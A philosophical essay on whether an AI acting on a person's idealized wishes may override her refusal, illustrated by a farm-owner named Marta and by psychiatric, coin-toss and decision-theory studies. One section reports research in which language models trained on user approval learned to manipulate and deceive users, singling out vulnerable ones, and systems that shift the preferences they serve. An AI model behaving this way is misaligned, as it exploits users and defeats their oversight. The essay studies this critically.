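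Later approval also doesn't always show a change of mind, because some involuntary patients never objected. In *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Suppose that a third of the European patients had also felt this way and still approved later. The remaining 30 percentage points of approval would then have to come from the other two thirds, so about 45% of the patients who had objected would have changed their minds. This calculation borrows a figure from another country, but the result is close to what Gardner and colleagues found by asking the same people twice.

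Approval also does not always grow with time. Priebe and colleagues report that at 20 English hospitals outside the main European sample, 45% of patients approved of their admission after one month and 50% after three. The Norwegian paper cites a larger English study of 22 hospitals, in which 40% considered their admission justified after a year. Different patients may have answered at each stage, so the fall from 50% to 40% could be due to which patients remained in the study. Even so, it does not support the idea that the rest would approve if researchers waited longer.

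After three months, approval ranged from 46% of patients in one country to 86% in another. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and social background did not explain this. Patients' views were among the most favourable in Slovakia and Germany, where the law gave them relatively strong protection, and the least favourable in England, where it gave them the least. Priebe and colleagues call any link between legal protection and approval speculative. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, an analysis of data from ten countries, found that 58% of patients who had received medication by force later considered their admission justified, compared with 65% of the others. Doctors may force medication on people who were already more hostile to treatment, so force may not have caused the difference. But if the manner of treatment does affect approval,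 the rates may reflect how well staff treated patients, whether or not the patients needed to be there.

*Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review written from an Indian perspective, reports that between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. The range comes from an earlier review by Katsakou and colleagues, and it is wide partly because researchers worded the question differently and asked it at different times.

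Katsakou and colleagues report that patients who still thought their admission wrong believed that less coercive care could have managed their problems. They saw the admission as an unjust infringement of their autonomy and a permanent threat to their independence. Ambivalent patients agreed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. These patients accept that something was wrong with them but dispute what other people were entitled to do about it, so they do not obviously lack insight. In a study that the Indian review describes, 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary ones said afterwards that they had been violated as a person.

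Eating disorders seem a better case for the thank-you theory, since the wish to avoid food is itself part of the illness. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, questioned 139 patients on admission to an American programme and again two weeks later. At first 46 of them did not agree that they needed to be in hospital, but within two weeks 20 of those had changed their minds. The adults had all entered voluntarily, though often under pressure from family or doctors, and 17 of the 30 who had not seen the need came to accept it. Among the patients under 18, whose parents had admitted them, only three of 16 did.

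The patients in the study felt as coerced after two weeks as they had on admission, but their opinion about whether they needed to be there had changed. An accompanying editorial, *Eating Disorders and Coercion*, welcomes the study and claims that the feeling of coercion does not last long, which this finding does not support.

### Five explanations of later approval

The thank-you theory assumes that patients approve because they have corrected a mistake, and there is some evidence for this. Gardner and colleagues considered whether patients looked back more kindly because they were in a better mood. A better mood should also have led to kinder answers about how fairly staff had treated them and how much pressure they had been under, but those answers were no kinder. Their opinions changed on one specific point. However, the researchers could not rule out that some patients had been unsure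 from the beginning and had denied needing hospital because they were arguing about it at the time. These patients would have become more willing to admit a doubt they already had.

People also adapt. If the system sold the farm, Marta might make friends in town and after some years have no wish to go back. But she might have been equally content had she stayed, in which case her contentment would not be evidence that the sale was right. To separate adaptation from real improvement, researchers need to know how people fare without the change. Levitt has such a comparison, because the people who got tails also had six months to get used to their situation. Adaptation could explain his result only if people adapt better to new circumstances than to old ones. The hospital studies have no such comparison. They followed patients whom doctors had admitted, but did not ask people whose refusals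 doctors had respected whether they were glad of that, and many might have been.

A third possibility is that people approve of a change to avoid regret. Levitt mentions that someone who has gone through a painful break-up may find it hard to admit that it was a mistake. His two-month survey gives some reason to take this seriously, because making an important change had clearly raised people's confidence that they had decided correctly, and their readiness to make the same decision again, but had not clearly made them happier. They may have approved of the change before it benefited them. Alternatively, they may have valued something other than happiness, or correctly foreseen that the benefits would come later. Levitt also found that friends reported about as large a difference in happiness between changers and non-changers as the people themselves did. This counts against self-deception,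 unless the changers had persuaded their friends too.

Patients may instead tell staff what they think staff want to hear. This is a serious problem for the eating-disorder study, because patients filled in the second questionnaire while still in treatment. Guarda and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hoped to please the team or worried that their answers would affect their discharge. It is a smaller problem for Gardner and colleagues, who questioned people after they had gone home, promised confidentiality and made clear that the interviewers were not clinical staff. About half of the patients in that study who had first denied needing hospital still changed their minds, so deference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

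Finally, the treatment may have changed the judgement that patients use to assess it. Guarda and colleagues suggest that eating again reverses the effects of starvation on thinking, which would restore patients' judgement. They also mention the influence of other patients and the ward's atmosphere, which could change a patient's opinion without improving her judgement. A patient who can think clearly again may give the same answer as one who has absorbed the outlook of the ward. Doctors can tell them apart to some extent by other signs, such as whether the patient has regained weight or can manage her own affairs. It is harder to say what the other signs would be for an idealized self, because the process she is asked to approve is the one that produced her.

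### Why neither group is much like Marta

Levitt's participants were undecided, and a coin toss was enough to sway some of them. Each already had reasons on both sides, so following the coin meant giving up little that they firmly valued. Marta, by contrast, has heard the case for selling and rejected it. The coin had the least influence on people who had said beforehand that they were unlikely to change, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when such people change anyway.

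Many of the patients did refuse firmly, but they were acutely ill, and doctors had evidence of this apart from the refusal, such as delusions or dangerous weight loss. Nobody has comparable evidence that Marta's judgement is impaired. A patient who recovers also often returns to the way she thought before she became ill, so when she approves of her treatment, she may be judging it as she would have then. An idealized Marta would reach her opinions after decades of imaginary reflection, and Marta herself has never held them.

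The stakes also differ. Anorexia can kill, so a doctor who knows that only four in ten patients will later approve of their treatment may still think it right to save the other six against their will. The justification is the value of keeping them alive, which doesn't depend on whether any of them later approve. A system that sold the farms of ten healthy people like Marta, and pleased four of them, would have no such justification for selling the other six farms.

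It also matters whether Marta's values would have changed by the time she looked back. The people in Levitt's coin-toss study changed their circumstances but judged the result by much the same values as before. Marta would do the same if only the farm were sold, so a survey of people whose property was sold against their wishes, for reasons they never came to share, would be more relevant than either body of evidence. If the system changed her values, as the hospitals sometimes changed their patients' judgement, she would be more likely to approve of the sale, but she would be judging it without the attachment that had made her refuse it.

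## The circularity of letting the idealized self judge the refusal

A system could run into the same difficulty without changing Marta. Suppose she refuses to let it sell the farm, and it consults its model of the idealized Marta about the refusal. The idealized Marta wants the sale to go ahead and attributes the refusal to habit. That judgment comes from the person whose authority Marta was refusing to accept.

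Anyone who overrules her on this basis is relying on an argument like this:

1. The idealized Marta's wishes settle what the system may do in Marta's name.
2. The idealized Marta wants the system to disregard Marta's refusal.
3. So the system may disregard it.

Marta can grant step 2, but she denied step 1 when she said "Do not act on that for me." The argument gives her no reason to reconsider, because it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

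Marta's supporters can make the same mistake in reverse by asking the present Marta whether her refusal should stand. She will say yes, but her answer settles the matter only if she is a good judge of it. Her opponents suspect that habit, fear or ignorance has distorted this judgement, and her answer can't show that it hasn't.

Circular reasoning can still reach a true conclusion, just as a witness who vouches for herself may be honest, but it gives doubters no new reason to believe it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) compares the problem to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to settle the question by voting under the best one.

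Yudkowsky tries to build consent into the calculation by asking Fred which of his desires should count. If today's Fred answers, someone like Marta could stop the process at the start by asking the system to count only her present wishes. If an extrapolated Fred answers, the system has to start extrapolating before he can say how he wants it done. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers have to choose a first definition of volition, and he admits that even handing the decision to humanity is a decision the programmers make.

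### When the two selves disagree

Here, a self "accepts" if it wants the system to act on the idealized Marta's wishes. The table gives the result of each of the four combinations under both views about who has authority.

| Present Marta | Idealized Marta | If the present Marta has authority | If the idealized Marta has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Act on the idealized wishes | Act on the idealized wishes |
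| Refuses | Refuses | Leave the decision to Marta | Leave the decision to Marta |
| Accepts | Refuses | Ask the idealized Marta, who declines | Leave the decision to Marta |
| Refuses | Accepts | Leave the decision to Marta | Act on the idealized wishes |

When the two selves agree, nobody has to decide which of them has authority, because the result is the same either way. Both could still be wrong, but neither could complain that the system had ignored her.

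If Marta accepts and her idealized self refuses, the disagreement is fairly easy to resolve. It is like a friend declining to be the executor of someone's will. The friend can't be made to do the job, so someone else has to do it. Similarly, the system would return the decision to Marta, perhaps with an explanation of why her idealized self refused.

The hard case is when Marta refuses to be idealized and her idealized self accepts it. Each then supports her own authority, and each is consistent. Listening to both again won't help, because neither changes her position.

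This case may be rarer than it seems, because wanting the farm sold is different from wanting the system to sell it over Marta's objection. An idealized Marta might think a sale would be best and also think that the person who lives on the farm should decide. She would then support Marta's refusal. A system that modeled only her view on the sale would miss this.

### Procedures that certify themselves

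The idealized Marta's acceptance may not settle the hard case. Although she knows more than Marta and has looked back at the process and found nothing wrong with it, idealization may be self-certifying, meaning that the person it produces approves of it whether or not it was sound.

John Rawls describes such a process in section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Two people of sound mind hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. A psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and in time both would sincerely hold their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not put them through it.

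Suppose a Catholic becomes a Quaker and a Quaker becomes a Catholic, and both are glad they converted. If being glad showed that each had moved to a better creed, Quakerism would be both better and worse than Catholicism. So a convert's approval, however sincere, can't by itself show that the conversion was an improvement.

Rawls was more concerned with permission than with evidence. He was discussing when people may decide for others who can't decide for themselves, and he wanted to reject the idea that any attack on someone's convictions is acceptable if it wins her consent later. His objection would therefore apply even if one of the two creeds were true and the process happened to convert someone to it.

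Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is "too cheap," meaning that the idealized self's approval is too easy to get. If a procedure leaves someone caring only about paperclips, she has a reason to be glad of it, because it set her to work making them. She may describe her brainwashing as seeing the light.

His subtler example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She can predict that she would approve of having read it, but she can't tell from this whether the book offers an insight or a kind of brainwashing.

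Carlsmith considers distrusting any influence that would have worked equally well with a different message. An orator who could persuade you of anything would fail this test. But people also become attached to whatever town or family they grow up with. Marta would presumably have loved a different farm if her parents had owned one, so the test would discredit her attachment along with the orator's speeches. It would also fail to flag the novel, which works only because of its content.

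We would expect a sound procedure that made Marta wiser to leave her pleased with it, so her approval doesn't show that the procedure is defective. But an unsound procedure may please the person it produces just as much. Yudkowsky similarly allows that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He is content with this as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live." But if the process has also shaped people's standards, the inhabitants of very different places might all call theirs nice.

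### What approval is worth

We can measure how much the idealized Marta's approval proves. Call a procedure sound if it idealizes Marta correctly. Suppose that before hearing the verdict we think it equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound procedure would win her approval 90% of the time. The probability that it is sound, given her approval, is then

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *u*),

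where *u* is the probability that an unsound procedure would also win her approval.

If *u* is 90%, the result is 50%, so her approval gives us no evidence about whether the procedure is sound. If *u* is 30%, the result is 75%, because out of 100 sound procedures and 100 unsound ones, the sound ones would get 90 approvals and the unsound ones 30. So 90 of the 120 approvals would go to sound procedures.

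| Chance that an unsound procedure wins approval | Probability it is sound after approval | Probability it is sound after disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

When approval is informative, disapproval is informative too. In the 30% case, disapproval lowers the probability that the procedure is sound from 50% to 12.5%. In the 90% case, it leaves the probability at 50%, because sound and unsound procedures are equally likely to displease the idealized Marta. Even then, her disapproval is a reason not to act on the procedure. If the procedure is sound, a well-informed Marta has rejected it, and people who believe in idealization should respect her answer. If it is unsound, nobody should use it. No similar argument works for approval, because approval is worthless if the procedure is unsound.

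Yudkowsky also gives more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its positive wishes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He later decided that rules like this might not belong in the system's initial design. If we applied this rule to Marta, a distant idealized self could more easily stop her from selling the farm than make her sell it.

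The calculation depends heavily on *u*, and the idealized Marta can't tell us what it is. To estimate it, someone has to know how often unsound procedures win approval, which requires identifying some of them without relying on the judgment of the people they produce. When psychiatric patients later approved of treatment they had refused, doctors could at least look for signs of recovery besides that approval.

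Versions of the idealized Marta produced by the same procedure share its faults, so approval from a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than approval from one. By contrast, if *u* was 30%, two independent approvals would together raise the probability of soundness to 90%.

A safeguard described by Arbital has a similar weakness. Some builders of a CEV system might fear that most of humanity would choose something monstrous even after extrapolation, such as legal slavery of artificial people. Arbital suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting their extrapolated selves vote yes or no on the result for everyone. This might catch a selfish majority, but it is much less likely to catch a fault in the extrapolation itself, because the same process produces the judges.

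### Systems that shape their own judges

Designers can weaken the evidence further by trying again after each disapproval. Suppose *u* is 30% and a team with an unsound procedure adjusts it up to ten times without fixing the fault, stopping when the idealized Marta approves. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A team with a sound procedure would almost certainly get approval too. Someone who hears only that the idealized Marta approved should raise the probability of soundness from 50% to about 51%.

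Machine learning can make this kind of adjustment automatically, to real people as well as to models of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied AI systems that influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, a problem that *Constructive Alignment* raised again in 2026. The usual mathematical description of such a task assigns a fixed score to each outcome, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the person's scores change over time, partly because of what the system does. They showed that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not truly want.

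Suppose a system could either help Marta run the farm or gradually persuade her to prefer life in town. Which option counts as better depends on who judges.

| What the system does | Score by her present wants | Score by the wants she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the farm | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her to prefer town | 2 | 9 |

A system that tries to satisfy the wants she ends up with will persuade her, because 9 is more than 6. One that tries to satisfy her present wants will help with the farm, but it would keep serving them even if she later changed her mind for good reasons of her own. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious, so they doubt the problem has a simple solution.

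Later experiments suggest the danger is practical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. Average approval would not have revealed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real people would fall for the same tactics.

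If designers rewarded a system for producing idealized selves that approved of its work, it could learn to produce agreeable ones. Marta and her friends might notice if someone spent months talking her out of loving her farm, but they would find it harder to notice the same change in a model of her. So idealization may not be safer, even though it needn't change anybody's mind.

### Learning and the learner's verdict

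Defenders of idealization can reply that the objection proves too much, because it applies to all learning. A child who can't read can't assess the value of literacy, and by the time she is an adult who praises her schooling, it has shaped her judgment. If that made her praise worthless, no one could defend any kind of education by citing what educated people think of it.

The reply has a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who proposed that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, states the underlying idea as a test of well-being. If someone who is fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for her. Such a judge has an obvious advantage over someone who knows only one option, and the idealized Marta would know far more than Marta about what each choice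 involves.

But we can usually check learning in other ways. Someone who has learned to read can follow a recipe she has never seen, and people who can't read can taste the result. Fred can open box B and find the diamond. Such checks would expose a school that produced confident graduates who couldn't read. We can similarly check much of what the idealized Marta knows, such as the farm's likely income or what a donation would achieve. Her conclusion that strangers' needs matter more than the family's land is much harder to check.

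Experiencing something can also change the person who judges it. Carlsmith imagines a bliss-producing machine whose users regularly come to regard it as the highest good because it rewards their brains so strongly. They know both the machine and ordinary life, so they seem to be competent judges. Yet someone who now cares about things besides pleasure could reasonably ask whether these users had learned something in the machine or only been changed by it.

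Ordinary life has similar effects. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, the philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. Whichever we choose, we will come to value some of what that life contains. So a woman might endorse her religious life after thirty years, even though she would have endorsed the secular one if she had chosen it. Her later approval carries some weight, since she could have come to hate the life she chose, but it doesn't show that she chose the better one.

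The reply shows that a changed person's approval can be good evidence. That evidence is strongest when other checks confirm that she has learned something, and weakest when she has only come to care about different things.

### What would make a procedure sound

The calculation assumed that some procedures correctly work out what Marta would want and others don't. It did not show why a correct procedure should have any authority over her. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that philosophers who appeal to idealized wants have trouble explaining this.

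Enoch's main example is a watch. It makes sense to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good condition is more likely to be right. But suppose the time did depend on the watch, so that it was three o'clock because the watch showed three. The reading could never be wrong, so accuracy would give us no reason to check the battery.

Many philosophers believe that something is good for a person because she would want it under ideal conditions. Enoch asks why they should prefer these idealized wants to her actual ones. They can't say that an idealized person is better at detecting what is good for her, because they deny that anything is good for her independently of her idealized wants. They might say that idealized wants lead to more plausible conclusions. Enoch replies that many theories could do that, and that a theory needs a further reason in its favour.

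His challenge leaves Marta's opponents with two options. If what is good for her doesn't depend on what she wants, the idealized Marta is a kind of expert witness, and we need evidence that she is reliable before we defer to her. If it does, her opponents must explain why a hypothetical person's wants should count for more than her own.

Sobel offers an explanation for the second option. People's wants, like Fred's request for box A, can rest on mistakes about their options. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though he would love it. Idealization gives people a more accurate idea of their options, so their wants respond to what the options are really like.

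Sobel compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions make sense even though her own taste determines her favourite, and the tester can choose them without knowing which flavour she will prefer. Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealize to get the answers they already wanted. He points out that what a highly idealized person would want is very hard to know, so idealization would be a strange way to rig a result.

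Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, indicates. Even if Sobel is right, his explanation covers only part of what idealization would do to the model of Marta. The precautions in the tasting let her existing sense of taste respond accurately. If the tester changed her sense of taste, he would find the favourite flavour of a different palate. Showing Marta what life in town would be like resembles cleansing her palate, but adding fifty years of growing up resembles giving her a new one. Some cases fall in between, because learning how much a donation would help someone may itself weaken Marta's attachment to the land.

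Enoch does allow philosophers one way out, which is to admit that they are proposing to revise ordinary thinking about value rather than describing it. Sobel notes that many leading defenders of idealization present their theories this way. Designers could likewise propose that an AI treat idealized wishes as Marta's own. But they would need reasons for the proposal, and it is not yet a reason that the idealized Marta would agree to it.

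### Acceptance in ordinary conditions

Rosati avoids part of the circle by giving the two Martas different roles. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she argues that something can be good for a person only if it meets two requirements. First, the person must be able to care about it for her actual self under suitable idealizing conditions. Second, those conditions must be ones whose results she would care about when thinking in ordinary good conditions. These include being awake, not being drugged or hypnotised, and thinking calmly and rationally without overlooking readily available information.

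On this view, the idealized Marta can judge whether Marta should sell the farm, but the actual Marta, when she is thinking clearly, decides whether that judgment counts. This rules out many procedures that are endorsed only by the self they produce. For example, a calm person who understands brainwashing has no reason to care what she would want after it, even if her brainwashed self would be pleased with the result.

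The requirement doesn't protect every refusal. If Marta refused in a panic, or without spending two minutes on the system's summary of the farm's finances, she wasn't judging in ordinary good conditions. But if she has heard the case calmly and still doesn't care what the idealized Marta would want, the system can't use the idealized Marta's wishes to show that the sale would benefit her. It could still argue that the sale would benefit the strangers who received the money, but that is a different reason for selling.

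Marta's judgement in ordinary conditions may be biased too, so a critic can ask why it should have this role. But everyone who argues for idealization has to rely on the same kind of judgement. Yudkowsky used it to write his proposal, and ordinary people will use it to decide which procedures an AI follows. If ordinary good judgement is too unreliable to reject a procedure, it seems too unreliable to choose one as well.

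Still, people can make bad choices in good conditions. Carlsmith points out that someone might prefer a procedure that fixed her beliefs early and left her permanently ignorant. Someone else might be torn between several procedures and need a way to resolve that conflict too. He also asks why a person's views about procedures should outrank everything else she cares about. Marta might approve of careful reflection in general but care much more about the farm than about any method.

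The timing of Marta's answer may matter too. Arbital compares people who want different things from an AI to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let experiments decide. It adds that people can agree on a method more easily before it has produced an answer. If Marta had approved of idealization until it threatened the farm, she might look like a scientist who rejects an experiment because she dislikes the result. But an unexpected result can also be evidence against a method. A thermometer that reads 300 degrees in a warm bath is broken. Carlsmith thinks we can similarly question a method of reflection because it would make us give up something we cherish. Marta can't check her values as easily as she can feel the bathwater, so she should be less confident that the method is at fault, but she can still count what it would make her give up as evidence against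 it.

### More than one idealized Marta

So far we have assumed that there is only one idealized Marta. Carlsmith doubts that any single idealization is privileged. One idealized Marta might read about distant famines before studying the farm's history, and another might read about them afterwards. Both would eventually know the same facts, but the order could affect what they care about, so one might accept the sale and the other refuse it.

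He considers three ways of choosing the right procedure. We could choose the one that gives a person all the facts. But if the facts Marta knows now don't settle how she should weigh loyalty against generosity, more facts may not settle it either. We could choose the procedure she favours now, but she may be mistaken or undecided. Or we could choose the one her idealized self would favour, which brings back the circularity.

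Idealization also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any procedure we describe might contain a mistake that a longer one would have caught.

More reflection also makes the result harder to assess. Carlsmith pictures a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light reflected by tiny machines, and can't explain their value in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see. He doesn't know whether the being has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to a volition he didn't understand, but he would want to understand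 the reason for doing so.

Carlsmith may be making too much of these differences. He admits that idealized versions of a person might agree about a lot, and doubts that many of his own would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all the idealized Martas accepted the sale, whatever method had produced them, their agreement would be better evidence than the approval of one. The methods might still share a fault, such as producing selves who undervalue attachments that are hard to put into words.

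A defender might therefore offer Marta a wager. If different methods agree, she will lose something important by ignoring them. If they disagree, no outcome is more correct than any other, so she loses nothing by following one. This might persuade someone with no firm views about what matters, but Marta has firm views, so the second half of the wager fails. If the methods disagree and she follows one that leads her to sell the farm, she gives up something she loves for an answer another method would have contradicted.

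Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can advise a person but can't bind her. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject such a self, even if every method of idealization led to it. How the friend would turn out under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

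The idealized Marta also has to decide whether to sell the farm, and she can't do so by asking what she would want if she were idealized, because she already is. She has to think about the farm, her family and the people the money could help. Yudkowsky similarly says that we can't ask our volitions for an answer if that is the only way of answering we know. The idealized Marta must therefore have reasons that don't depend on her own authority, and the system may be able to explain some of them to Marta.

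On Carlsmith's view, a refusal can still be unwise. He accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they want. If Marta is keeping the farm because she believes it will support her in old age, but it is about to go bankrupt, she is making a mistake even if none of her idealized selves has authority over her. Carlsmith also admits that he has no complete account of how a choice can set its own standard without being arbitrary.

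## Tests the present person can apply, and what a finding of bias permits

An idealized Marta's approval can't show that the actual Marta was wrong to refuse, because a faulty procedure might also produce someone who approves of it. But Marta may be able to find a mistake herself. Someone could show her that two of her answers conflict and ask whether she wants to change either. Decision researchers have used this method since the 1960s, mostly with choices between gambles.

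### Savage's change of mind

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put some choices to Leonard Savage, a statistician with a new theory of rational choice. Savage's answers broke one of his own rules, that whatever two options have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. In his 1954 book, Savage discussed four gambles of this kind and pictured them as a lottery with 100 tickets.

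| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. He then noticed that, in each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is chosen. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so he switched to gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. Only gamble 1 guarantees a prize, and a cautious person may care about that.

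Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, accept that Savage reasoned his way out of what he regarded as an error, but deny that his example supports economists who claim to identify and counteract other people's errors. An inconsistency shows that something is wrong but not which preference to correct, and Savage could also have become consistent by switching to gamble 2. Suppose Marta refuses £400,000 for the farm but says she would never have paid that much for it. She might conclude that she should sell, or that she had underestimated what the farm was worth to her.

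The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a standard that leaves this decision to the person concerned. According to Dietrich and colleagues, behaviour is rational for someone under this standard if she doesn't want to change it after seeing it analysed.

### What people do when researchers point out a conflict

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives decisions that tempted them to break rules like Savage's. He then discussed the violations with them in person, and many changed their answers. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people Allais's problem, with no real money at stake, and then showed each of them a written argument against the choices they had made. When the participants chose again, few of those who had broken the rule changed their minds, and breaking it remained the most common pattern.

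In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A when the choice is between A and C. About 85% accepted each of six such rules. The researchers then gave participants 33 questions about gambles, picked because people often break these rules when answering them. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it.

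Finally, the computer showed participants each conflict between their rules and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and one randomly selected decision determined their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule to test whether people would accept any rule a researcher showed them. One opposite rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C. Only about one in ten participants accepted the opposite rules.

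The table shows how participants dealt with the conflicts. The remaining few per cent in each row made other changes. "Independence" is the rule that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery between A and some third gamble to the same lottery with B in place of A. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people.

| Rule in conflict with choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
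|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people were more than twice as likely to change their choices to fit a sensible rule as to fit its opposite. This supports the view that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But online participants were equally willing to change their choices to fit independence or its opposite, once they had accepted the rule. Some may have misunderstood the rules or gone along with whatever was on the screen. A revision is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless we know how readily the same people revise for a bad reason.

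### Why the results differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results differ from Slovic and Tversky's partly because the two studies tested different rules. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, people whose choices violated the rule about A, B and C changed them in 66% of cases, about twice the rate for independence. The rule closest to Savage's produced only 22 conflicts. Participants changed their choices in about 12 of these, left the conflict alone in nine, and never dropped the rule. So the average of 47% is weak evidence about Allais's problem, and the evidence most comparable to Slovic and Tversky's is limited.

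Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed conflicts only to people who had already accepted the rule, whereas Slovic and Tversky included everyone. Including everyone would have changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall revision rate only modestly, since 85% of people accepted the rules. Even if none of the other 15% had revised, the rate would have fallen only from 47% to about 40%. The earlier acceptance could still matter, because someone who has just accepted a rule may feel committed to it and therefore change a choice she would otherwise have defended.

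Slovic and Tversky also asked everyone to reconsider, including people who had followed the rule, so they could detect changes away from it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't ask people whose choices already fitted a rule to choose again, partly because they expected participants to get tired. In their experiment, a person who chose almost at random would sometimes become consistent by accident on the second attempt, and this would count as correcting a mistake. People changed their choices to fit even the opposite rules in 20% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how much this and similar effects matter.

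Participants may also want to please the researcher. MacCrimmon's face-to-face discussions probably created the most pressure, because an expert explained to executives why their answers looked inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this pressure by using neutral wording and letting participants "give themselves advice" through the rules they had accepted. But the screen showed participants how their choices violated the rule and which choices would have followed it, without making a case for the original choices. Still, Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that Slovic and Tversky found few revisions even after explaining the violations directly, which suggests that pressure alone doesn't change many choices.

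Defenders of idealization might hope that better understanding would settle these disagreements. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined the principle that the better people understand a sound rule, the more they tend to follow it, partly by asking whether more reflective people were more likely to do so. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, replied that there was little evidence that the principle could help anyone choose between rival theories of rationality.

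Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results also give the principle little support. Participants answered puzzles designed to measure how readily they questioned an obvious but wrong answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, people with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores were about as likely to change their choices (27%) as to drop the rule (30%). If thoughtful people disagree about a simple rule for gambles, we shouldn't assume that further thought would lead Marta to accept idealization.

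### Testing Marta's refusal

Marta could apply the same method to each of her five possible grounds for refusing. In every case she has to recognise the mistake herself.

| Ground | Test | Result that would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Describe the choice with each option as the existing state | Her answers differ, she can't justify the difference, and she withdraws the refusal |
| Ignorance | Give her the relevant facts on both sides | A fact she accepts removes her reason for refusing |
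| Fear | Try small steps that she can undo | The harm she predicted doesn't happen, and she can't say why it still might |
| Distrust | Check the system against a standard she sets beforehand | The system meets the standard, and she can't say what is still missing |
| Attachment to present values | Check any factual belief behind the attachment | The belief is false, and the attachment disappears with it |

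To test for habit, a tester could first ask Marta whether it should matter that an arrangement is already in place. She then answers two questions on different days. In one, she can let a system start acting on her idealized wishes. In the other, it has done so for years without selling the farm, and she can switch it off. If the farm had been sold, she could reasonably answer that she had built a different life. If she refuses to start the system but would leave it running, the tester shows her both answers. She might withdraw her refusal, or decide that she ought to switch the system off in the second story too, which would make her refusal firmer. If she leaves the conflict unresolved, as people did with over a third of the conflicts in the laboratory, she may be biased, tired or unable to put a good reason into words.

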